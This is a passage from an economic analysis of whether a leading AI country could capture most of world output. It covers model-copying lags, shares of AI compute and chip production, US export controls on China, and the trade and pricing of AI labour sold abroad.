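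Followers also learn from people who change jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. It is harder to know how much followers gain by theft. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. Stealing a model's weights would help a follower more than stealing documents, because it would get the finished model at once instead of only saving some research.

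### What a lag is worth

Suppose that AI makes the leader's output double every $D$ months, and that the followers start to grow at the same speed $L$ months later. By then the leader's output has doubled $L/D$ times. From then on everyone grows equally fast, so the leader keeps what it has gained relative to the others, which is a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

A constant lag keeps followers close to the leader only while growth is slow. With a four-month lag, the leader's output is less than 1 per cent above the followers' if output doubles every 30 years, 26 per cent above if it doubles every year, and 16 times as large if it doubles every month.

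The leader's output must double about one and a half times relative to the rest of the world's to go from 26 per cent of world output to half, and a little over eight times to reach 99 per cent. For each lag, there is therefore a growth rate at which the leader would reach a given share before the others had started their own AI-driven growth.

| Followers' lag | Doubling time needed to reach 50 per cent | Doubling time needed to reach 99 per cent |
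|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.7 months | 15 days |
| 6 months | 4 months | 22 days |
| 8 months | 5.3 months | 30 days |

If output doubled in a year, the pace Davidson expects for physical capital just after AGI, and other countries were eight months behind the United States, its share of world output would rise from 26 to only 36 per cent. They would have to be 18 months behind for its share to reach half. The lags measured since 2023 are therefore too short to produce a majority unless growth becomes at least twice as fast as that pace, and probably faster.

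These calculations assume that a country's whole economy lags the leader's by as much as its AI models do. The economic lag could be much longer if a follower has too few chips to run the models or needs years to build robots and factories. It could also be shorter if the follower can buy the leader's AI instead of waiting for its own.

A model that matches the leader on tests may still be of little use at work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. The claim about R1 is probably too strong, but if it is roughly right, open models became useful for such work about a year and a half after they had seemed to catch up.

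### Will copying speed up too?

If growth accelerated, followers could keep their share of world output only by copying faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that they could, and disputed the point with Davidson in the comments on the Forethought essay. He argues that leaks, spying and taking products apart all happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, a six-month lag would equal 50 years of progress at the normal pace.

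Kokotajlo also expects some of the channels to close. Once AI systems do all the research, no employee will know the important secrets, so nobody can sell them or take them to another company. He thinks preventing leaks by AI systems would be much easier than preventing leaks by a whole industry of people. A country with weaker AI would also find it harder to hack the leader.

Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but he suspects only a small share of technology spreads in these ways. He thinks companies reveal more through what they sell and publish, as OpenAI did with o1.

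Davidson's main reply, that AI would speed up copying too, depends on how good the followers' AI is. Kokotajlo makes a rough estimate from *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. In it, when the leader's research is a hundred times faster than normal, the AI of a project six months behind is still below the level of the best human researchers. That AI would speed up copying, but by far less than a hundred times. Kokotajlo calls the scenario an "extremely unconfident best guess", so the estimate is more an illustration than a forecast.

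However, followers might not have to rely on their own AI. Davidson argues that if several American companies competed to sell AI, a German manufacturer could use it to copy American products. An AI company would have little reason to refuse, since the products would belong to other firms. But if a single company had developed both the AI and the products, it would have a strong reason to stop customers from using the AI to copy the products. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest when one company controls the best AI, or when the government restricts what all AI companies sell.

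Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how soon AI would transform industry. Davidson accepts that a country could outgrow the world if it held more than half of all useful physical capital within six months of the end of a software intelligence explosion. A country starting with 26 per cent would have to double its capital every four months, and one starting with a smaller share would have to grow faster. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether growth could be that fast so soon. Kokotajlo expects industry to start growing rapidly before the software explosion ends. He puts the probability that superintelligent AI develops something like tiny self-copying machines in under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

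Experience since 2023 doesn't give much support to either Davidson or Kokotajlo. AI has become far better at helping programmers in both China and the United States, yet the lag on Epoch's general index has not shortened. That counts slightly against Davidson's view that AI speeds up copying as much as invention. But American companies have also become more secretive and the US government has restricted chip exports, which could have hidden a gain in copying speed. People also still directed most AI research in these years, while Kokotajlo's argument is about a time when they no longer do.

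### Models that the public cannot use

Most of these comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Epoch warns that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable ones, so its estimate may be too low. Suppose that the leader keeps a model to itself for $h_L$ months before release and the follower keeps its own for $h_F$ months. Then

$$\text{true lag} = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_F$$

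Suppose an American company releases a model four months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases a matching model six months later, one month after finishing its own. The gap between release dates is six months, but the Chinese company finished its model nine months after the American one. Outsiders rarely know how long either company waited before release.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, but CAISI was able to test it. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 57 per cent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, did better than Mythos Preview on another hacking test and almost as well at rewriting programs. In the spring of 2026, the restricted model was therefore well ahead of the best public one only in some skills. Other models are harder to compare. For example,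 Epoch lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score on its general index.

Withholding a model can make the lag longer as well as harder to see, since other companies cannot distil a model without access to it. Kokotajlo expects a company with superintelligent AI to keep its best systems for itself and sell the second-best. The lag between released models could then stay at six months while the real lag grew. At first this would have little effect on shares of world output, because a model that few people use adds little to a country's production. But the effect could later be large if the company used the withheld model to speed up its own research.

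The hidden part of the lead also matters to people who want to slow AI development down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A government that acted on this would need to know how advanced the unreleased models are at both its own companies and Chinese ones. It could require its own companies to disclose this, but it would probably have to rely on spies to learn about the Chinese models.

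## Who has the chips and power to run copied AI

A country that copies an AI model needs chips and electricity for every copy it runs. The number of AI workers it can run therefore depends on its compute, meaning its AI chips and the data centres that house them. In RAND's simulation, scarce hardware holds back the leader, but at present the followers have a much worse shortage.

### From a model to a workforce

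Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The measure ignores memory and software, which also affect how fast a model runs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the equipment lasts four years and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each H100-equivalent costs about $21,000 a year, of which electricity is only $1,500.

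Suppose two countries have the same model and 10 million human workers each. The country with less computing power has one Horinger and the other has five. Suppose also, only for illustration, that one H100-equivalent can run enough copies to do the work of ten people.

| | One Horinger | Five Horingers |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 405,000 |
| AI workers (millions) | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| All workers, human and AI (millions) | 10.8 | 14.1 |
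| All workers if both countries' compute grows a hundredfold (millions) | 91 | 415 |

The second country has five times as much compute as the first. This gives it only 30 per cent more labour to begin with, but 4.6 times as much once compute in both countries has grown a hundredfold. A gap in compute therefore makes little difference while people do most of the work, but once AI does most of it, the gap in labour is almost as large as the gap in compute.

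An AI worker in this example costs about $2,100 a year. At that price most employers would want more of them, so the supply of chips would limit how many they could use. The first country could catch up with $25.6 billion and another 680 megawatts of power, if a supplier would sell it the chips.

### Where the compute is

According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI compute in May 2025. The figure comes from Epoch AI's database of large computing clusters, in which China is second with 15 per cent. The database covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the database's figures for China are lower bounds because outsiders can verify so little.

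*Geopolitics of AI* summarises a broader estimate that Epoch has since made from customs records and domestic production. Epoch also tracks who owns the chips, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Share of AI compute (per cent) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location, May 2025 | 74 | 15 |
| Chips since 2022, by destination, published October 2026 | 72 | about 10 |
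| Chips, by owner, end of 2025 | 71 (five companies) | just over 5 |

The choice of method changes China's share but barely affects the American share. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share of ownership to about 9 per cent.

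The location of an AI supercomputer is also weak evidence of who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems from another country.

The United States already has a majority of the world's compute, but only 26 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. If AI did all the work and each country's output were proportional to its compute, the United States would produce 72 per cent of world output, even if every country had the same model. Countries other than the United States and China would produce 18 per cent, down from 57 per cent today. Real output also needs factories, materials and land, which are spread much more evenly across countries than chips are, so the 72 per cent figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

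In *AI chips*, Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total compute grows at that pace, a sevenfold gap puts China about 26 months behind the United States in compute, whereas its models are roughly half a year behind. If the rest of the world's economies lagged by the same 26 months and US output doubled every year, the US share of world output would rise from 26 to 61 per cent before growth took off elsewhere.

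### Electricity and building time

China has the advantage in electricity. It generates twice as much as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, and is adding capacity faster. In 2024 it installed more than 350 gigawatts of wind and solar power, while the United States added about 50 gigawatts from all sources. Wind and solar plants usually run well below capacity, but even at a sixth of capacity, China's new plants would supply nearly 60 gigawatts.

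That is more than all the world's AI chips need. Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If each drew 2.1 kilowatts, as at Horinger, which is inefficient by American standards, together they would draw 36 gigawatts, or about 3 per cent of China's electricity. China could easily power several times its present compute if it had the chips.

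In the United States, power supply is the tighter constraint. Power plants that opened there in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier. Data centres can be built much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first large one, in Memphis, in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. The Council on Foreign Relations says that worries about the cost of living, jobs and the environment have led some state governments to resist new data centres, and that American firms increasingly build abroad.

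Chip factories take even longer to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which according to Stanford HAI makes almost every leading AI chip, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached mass production there in late 2024. TSMC already knew how to make the chips, while a follower without its machines and experience would also have to develop the process. A country that waited until it had copied a model to start making its own AI chips would need years before it could run the model on them.

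### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so its output would equal 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Nvidia would therefore ship more computing power in one year than the total Stanford counted. National shares of computing power could change quickly if the new chips went to different countries from the existing ones, but few now go to China.

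Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Processors are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it used all of its advanced capacity for them.

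Epoch estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output, measured by arithmetic speed, would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This measure somewhat understates Huawei's position, because much of the work of running a model is moving data in and out of memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. Even in an optimistic scenario, where China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold in four years, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia will have passed that level in 2026, so a China that relied on Huawei would still be more than four years behind in chip production.

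### Export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the newest. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included a 25 per cent tariff, tests in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. By May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Reuters' sources in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

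Few of these chips reached the mainland, mainly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, as Financial Express reports, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's production for the year. Nvidia then stopped shipping. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason and had sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the previous quarter.

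Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, which Epoch AI described in April 2026 as generally legal. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of that route. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, less than 1 per cent of Horinger's computing power. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for such companies.

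The rule's effect will depend on enforcement. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past simpler controls. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures.

China can retaliate because the United States can't make AI chips alone either. It depends on TSMC for manufacturing and, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, on China for critical minerals. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is partly a response to this dependence. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, its members range from Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, to Qatar, which invests in data centres.

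The Council also reports that members' economies grew by 2.5 per cent a year from late 2022 to late 2025, against 1.1 per cent in the G7 group of rich countries, and links this to the members' forward-looking view of technology. The comparison is very weak evidence because the partnership began only in December 2025 and Japan belongs to both groups. Pax Silica could help an American majority by keeping machines, materials and money flowing to American companies, but it would also give the suppliers a reason to ask for something in return.

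### Do the controls widen the gap?

Some evidence suggests that export controls limit China's computing power. Council on Foreign Relations analysts calculate that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Limits on chipmaking machines also keep SMIC's transistor density at about half of TSMC's, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.

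The argument against a ban is that it gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and Huawei has since become the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least nominally. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials allowed H200 sales partly because they thought access to the chips might slow China's drive for chip independence.

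According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek also optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it used them for some of the training. Epoch AI reports that an earlier attempt to train a DeepSeek model on Huawei's chips failed even with Huawei's engineers on site. It argues that heavier use will expose such problems and help Huawei fix them, but it still expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

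Both effects are probably real. The controls reduce China's compute now, while the switch to domestic chips may raise it after 2030. If AI comes to do most work within a few years, the controls will have widened the gap when it matters most. If that takes until the late 2030s, they may have helped to create a second chip industry that the United States can't control. Beijing's refusal of the H200s complicates the argument for selling, because it suggests that China's government would push for domestic chips even if Washington allowed exports.

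### Countries with neither chips nor models

Most countries can use AI without making chips or training models. They can download an open model and rent the compute, or pay a foreign company for the finished service. Renting works as long as the owner of the compute, and the government that controls the owner's chips, allow it. The November rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so the US government could use the same method against other customers.

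Hosting data centres gives a country somewhat more security. The United Arab Emirates is building them with OpenAI and Nvidia under the name Stargate, and Saudi Arabia has founded an AI company, Humain, with a $10 billion venture fund. The Gulf states have money and energy but still need American chips, and Epoch AI warns that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt their investment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will own about 11 per cent of the world's compute by 2031, more than twice Europe's share. China would own 15 per cent and the United States about 69 per cent, so the spread of data centres would barely reduce the American majority.

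The new rule may also favour American owners abroad. Advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an exemption for recipients headquartered in the United States that report monthly. An American company could therefore find it easier than a Malaysian one to build a data centre in Malaysia.

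Countries need more than compute to put AI to work. The Council of Economic Advisers lists electricity, internet access, digital skills and AI that works in local languages among the other requirements, and reports that low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of AI use in 2024. Rich countries can fall short too. A Council on Foreign Relations article cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, in which lack of skills was the most common barrier to wider use. The article also ranks the Emirates and Singapore near the top for the share of people using AI, and the United States twenty-fourth. A small country can therefore adopt AI faster than the leader, at least while people need only modest amounts of compute. Replacing most of its workforce with AI would take far more compute, and the country would then depend on how much its suppliers let it have.

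### When machines build the data centres

Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up compute production further would require dramatic changes in the economy. Robots that could build power stations and chip factories would be such a change. They would shorten the time a follower needs to catch up, but they would also speed up the leader's growth in the meantime.

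The leader's gain still depends on the lag divided by the doubling time. With a lag of four years and a doubling time of two, a country with 26 per cent of world output reaches 58 per cent. It reaches the same share if automation cuts the lag to one year and the doubling time to six months. The barrier becomes less important only if automation shortens the lag by a larger factor than the doubling time.

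Much of a follower's delay in chipmaking comes from having to learn what TSMC and its suppliers already know. A copied AI model could help with this, and the follower has to solve each problem only once. But a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute could run far fewer AI researchers on those problems, and it would still have to test machines and do trial production.

If full automation ended catch-up growth, China would need to build faster than the United States to close the sevenfold gap in compute, even with equally good chips. Its high saving rate and larger electricity supply suggest that it might. If the ratio of Chinese to American compute rose by 10 per cent a year, China would catch up in about 20 years. At 30 per cent, it would take a little over seven.

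## Selling AI labour to other countries

A country with most of the world's compute can sell AI labour, meaning the work its AI systems do in place of people, to customers abroad. The fees could raise its share of world output even if most of the world's factories and offices stayed in other countries. The gain depends on how much AI labour foreigners would buy and how far its price would fall as it became abundant.

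### The business today

Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI told investors that month that its sales had reached $50 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and workers receive about half of it. The two companies' combined sales equal about 0.1 per cent of world output, or 0.2 per cent of what the world's workers earn.

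Their contribution to American exports is smaller, because these figures include sales to Americans. Much of the revenue also goes to suppliers. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and the part that pays for making chips in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese output. The two figures are also not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of some sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share.

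However, sales are growing extremely fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the two companies' combined annualised sales tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Each company's sales grew by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, sales would grow almost fivefold in a year, although Anthropic's growth had slowed from more than 140 per cent in the previous quarter.

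If American AI replaced foreign workers and world output stayed the same, the United States would need AI exports of about $29 trillion a year to raise its share of world output from 26 per cent to half. If the two companies' sales kept growing at the third quarter's pace, they would reach that level in about three and a half years. But $29 trillion is nearly two-thirds of what other countries now pay their workers. If the exports added to world output instead of replacing part of it, they would have to be twice as large. Selling this much AI labour would almost certainly lower its price.

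### What abundance does to the price

Suppose that buyers everywhere choose between the leader's products and everyone else's. Let $Q$ be the leader's quantity divided by the others' quantity, and $p$ the leader's price divided by theirs. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is a constant $\sigma$, demand follows

$$Q = a\,p^{-\sigma}$$

where $a$ reflects buyers' tastes. To sell a larger relative quantity, the leader has to accept a relative price proportional to $Q^{-1/\sigma}$. The ratio of its sales value to the others' is $pQ$, which is therefore proportional to $Q^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$. If the leader's relative quantity rises $x$-fold, the ratio of sales values changes by a factor of

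$$x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

If a leading country has 25 per cent of world sales, its sales are a third of all other countries' combined. Suppose the quantity it sells then rises a hundredfold relative to theirs. With an elasticity of 2, its relative price falls to a tenth of its earlier level, so its sales rise tenfold relative to the others' and its share reaches 77 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the price falls to a hundredth and the share doesn't change. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to a ten-thousandth and the share drops to 0.3 per cent.

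| Elasticity | Share after a tenfold rise (per cent) | Share after a hundredfold rise (per cent) | Rise needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | More output lowers the share |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | More output has no effect |
| 1.5 | 42 | 61 | 27-fold |
| 2 | 51 | 77 | 9-fold |
| 2.6 | 58 | 85 | 6-fold |
| Perfect substitutes | 77 | 97 | 3-fold |

These shares are measured at the new market prices. At the old prices, the leader would have 97 per cent of output after a hundredfold rise, whatever the elasticity. A country could therefore produce many times the quantity that the rest of the world does and still be unable to buy much with its output.

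The elasticity probably depends on what AI can do. Forethought expects AI's intellectual labour to be strongly complementary to manual labour, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. A country that exported only intellectual labour would then face a low elasticity, since a factory that can build only ten designs gains little from a thousand more. If the leader's robots could make the same cars and houses as everyone else's workers, its products would compete directly with theirs and the elasticity would be much higher.

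The price of AI of a given quality has fallen steeply. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI institute showing that the lowest price for a model matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which developers measure use. Sales still tripled in 2024, so buyers seem to have responded strongly to lower prices. But newer models were also more capable, and AI was a tiny part of what firms bought. Demand could respond much less to price cuts once AI already does most of the work it can do.

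A leader facing a low elasticity would earn more by selling less. A single company could hold back supply to keep the price up, but competing companies could not, because each would gain by undercutting the others. The very low shares in the table therefore apply to a leader whose companies compete and keep producing AI labour instead of moving their resources into scarcer products.

### Terms of trade and the stability of world incomes

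*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) uses this price effect to explain why the gaps between rich and poor countries changed so little between 1960 and 1990. In its model, each country makes its own kinds of product with capital alone, and twice as much capital makes twice as many goods. Trammell and Patel use the same equation for full automation, where a country that saves more than the others grows faster forever. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, trade prevents this, because a country that builds up capital faster than average has to sell more of its products abroad, which worsens its terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to that of its imports). Investment there becomes less profitable, and in the long run every country grows at the same rate.

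The evidence comes from changes in export and import prices between 1965 and 1985. A simple comparison shows no link between a country's growth and its terms of trade, because better technology can improve both at once. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore isolate the growth of countries that started out poor relative to their schooling and life expectancy and were catching up by accumulating capital. Among these countries, the terms of trade worsened by 0.6 points for each extra percentage point of growth. In their model, that implies an elasticity of about 2.6.

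At that elasticity, the price effect would slow the leader but wouldn't prevent a majority, because a sixfold rise in relative quantity would still be enough. The figure is for ordinary exports over twenty years, so applying it to a hundredfold rise in AI labour is risky. The model also assumes an elasticity above 1, which rules out a country becoming poorer by producing more.

The model is more informative about whether a majority would last. With the paper's parameters, a country that is behind closes about 1.1 per cent of the gap to its long-run position each year, so half the gap remains after 60 years. With world growth of 30 per cent a year, the same formula gives about 16 years. Trade could therefore restore some of the catch-up growth that Trammell and Patel expect automation to end, even without any copying.

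However, countries need not end up equally rich in the long run. In the model, if two countries are alike except that one saves twice as large a fraction of its income, that country eventually becomes about 40 times as rich as the other. Acemoglu and Ventura acknowledge that their model produces larger income differences than exist in the real world, so 40 is too high. But even if the distribution of world income is stable, one country could still have most of it.

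New kinds of product also weaken the price effect. Let $k$ be a country's capital and $\mu$ the number of different products it makes. Its income relative to the world's is then proportional to

$$\mu^{1/\sigma}\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

If a country's capital grows a hundredfold and its list of products stays the same, the extra output pushes down the price of what it sells. If the list also grows a hundredfold, the two exponents add up to 1 and income rises a hundredfold. A leader whose AI kept inventing products that nobody else could make would therefore avoid the fall in price, but only until other countries learned to make them.

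### One supplier or several

Much of the trade in AI labour might resemble Forethought's example of a German factory that builds robots with instructions from American AI. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most factories and workers are there, and the robots would then build the next generation in the same places. A single American seller of such AI could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several companies competed, the German firms might keep most of it.

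Suppose a factory sells robots worth 100 a year. Engineers and managers cost 40, and the other 60 goes to factory-floor workers and the owners. An AI system can replace the engineers and managers at a running cost of 2. A single supplier can charge almost 40 before the factory would rather keep its staff, whereas competing suppliers would push the fee down towards 2. The gap between these two fees widens if the AI also doubles the factory's output at unchanged prices and its running cost doubles to 4.

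| | One supplier | Several suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| American fee, same factory output | Just under 40 | About 2 |
| German output | Just over 60 | About 98 |
| American fee, doubled factory output | Just under 140 | About 4 |
| German output | Just over 60 | About 196 |

If output doubled, a single AI supplier would earn the United States 70 per cent of the value that the factory and the AI create together, while competing suppliers would earn it 2 per cent. If the robot makers also competed with one another, German buyers might end up with much of Germany's share.

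Several suppliers now compete on price. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in 2026 partly to aggressive price cuts. In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), the investor Dan Niles says that price competition is increasing and that operating margins are falling at OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor's remark is weak evidence, but the price cuts are consistent with it. Open models limit prices further. Even if all American laboratories merged, a German factory could use the best open model, which is about half a year behind, so it would pay the American company only for the difference in quality.

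Even if US companies compete with each other, the US government could still try to get close to a monopoly price by taxing foreign sales of AI. Acemoglu and Ventura observe that a country with unique products has market power and might use an export tax to exploit it. The tax would raise the price abroad and give the government the revenue, but it would also make Chinese and open models more attractive.

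A high fee does not necessarily count towards American output. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), competition removes the ordinary return on capital, and the lasting surplus comes from foreign-owned intellectual property. The owner can also change where it records that income in response to taxes. If an American company recorded its fees from Germany in an Irish subsidiary that held the rights to the AI, those fees could count towards Irish output.

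### How a foreign monopolist would set its fees

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys all its AI from one foreign supplier. The supplier charges a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee for each firm, and both fees leave the country. Firms in one sector can adopt AI and stop employing unskilled workers, who then crowd into the other sector and push down wages there.

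The supplier typically raises its fees until firms are almost indifferent between AI and their old methods. Suppose the access fee equals a firm's other fixed costs, and the elasticity of substitution between firms' products is 3. Firms then adopt AI only if it cuts their running costs by at least 29 per cent. But the fee doubles their fixed costs, so the market supports only half as many firms for a given national income. In the model, this loss of variety exactly offsets what consumers gain from a 29 per cent cut in running costs.

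The same cancellation occurs whenever the combined fees reach the limit of what firms will accept. Consumers then gain from AI only because lower wages have made the old method cheaper too, and the people who earn those wages lose. Athey and Scott Morton therefore warn against capping only one of the fees, because the supplier would raise the other until the combination reached that limit again.

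Falling wages also limit what the leader can earn. As more firms adopt AI, displaced workers become cheaper to hire, so a firm saves more by switching back to people. The leader has to lower its fees to keep its customers. An estimate of AI exports based on today's foreign wage bill is therefore too high even for a monopolist, unless its AI does work that people could not do at any wage.

A monopoly also reduces the total gain from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that a monopolist restricts the supply of AI, so workers whose skills complement it earn less than they would under competition. Because the monopolist takes a larger share of a smaller total, other countries lose more than the leader gains.

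### A country that imports AI agents

Levy Yeyati, an economist at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella and the Inter-American Development Bank, asks what happens to a country that hands work to foreign AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks. His model has three sectors. One makes tradable goods, another provides local services such as accounting that agents can partly take over, and the third, which includes personal care, needs people. The country has to pay for its agents with exports, so its national income $E$ is

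$$E = \frac{(1-\mu_T)\,Y_T}{\gamma_T+\gamma_N\,\mu_N}$$

Here $Y_T$ is the value of tradable production, $\gamma_T$ and $\gamma_N$ are the fractions of spending that go to tradables and to local services, and $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the fractions of each sector's revenue that go to foreign AI agents. Using these agents in local services raises the denominator without increasing exports. When an accountant in São Paulo replaces her staff with an American agent, her clients are still Brazilian, but part of what they pay now has to leave the country in dollars. A Brazilian exporter that does the same also pays foreigners, but its lower costs let it sell more abroad.

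Levy Yeyati's model uses Brazil's spending and income shares from 2014, before generative AI. If AI agents take over half of the tasks in local services, national income falls by 19 per cent and paid working hours fall by about a quarter. Tradable production would have to grow by 24 per cent to prevent the fall in income. If agents took over half of exporters' tasks instead, exporters would have to expand by 41 per cent to keep income from falling. In the model, they would expand by 62 per cent if agents cost half as much as people, but by only 17 per cent if agents cost four-fifths as much.

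The price of agents depends on how the supplier and the buyer divide the saving. Let $\zeta$ be the supplier's bargaining share, between 0 and 1. Without taxes on agents, the price is

$$P = \zeta \times \text{human cost} + (1-\zeta) \times \text{cost of running the agent}$$

The buyer keeps the whole saving if the seller's bargaining share is 0, as under competition, but pays almost as much as for a person if the share is close to 1.

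In the model, when Brazil first starts using agents, its value added at constant prices rises only if agents cost less than about 15 per cent as much as people in local services, or less than about 66 per cent in tradables. The supplier always charges at least its bargaining share, $\zeta$, times the human cost. A share above about 0.15 therefore rules out a gain in local services, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run, and a share above about 0.66 rules one out in tradables. For Mexico the thresholds are 0.17 in local services and 0.45 in tradables. Nobody has measured the bargaining share of an actual AI supplier.

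Consumption can rise even though income falls, because local services become cheaper. In the example where agents take half of Brazil's local-service tasks, income falls by 19 per cent whatever the agents cost. Brazilians can still consume about 12 per cent more if agents cost 5 per cent as much as people, but they consume about 9 per cent less if agents cost half as much as people. Consumption stays the same when agents cost about 18 per cent as much as people.

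The foreign supplier receives about 7 per cent of Brazil's original income in all of these cases. The price of the agents doesn't change this payment, because the basic version of the model sets the elasticity between tasks at 1. If every country except the United States had Brazil's economy and bought its agents from American companies, the American share of world output would rise from 26 to about 34 per cent. More than half of that rise would come from lower incomes elsewhere, and the rest from the payments for agents.

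That extrapolation is rough, because Levy Yeyati models one small country that can export more without lowering the world price. If all countries exported more to pay for agents, the price would probably fall. His equations imply that a 10 per cent fall in export prices would cut Brazil's income by about 22 per cent.

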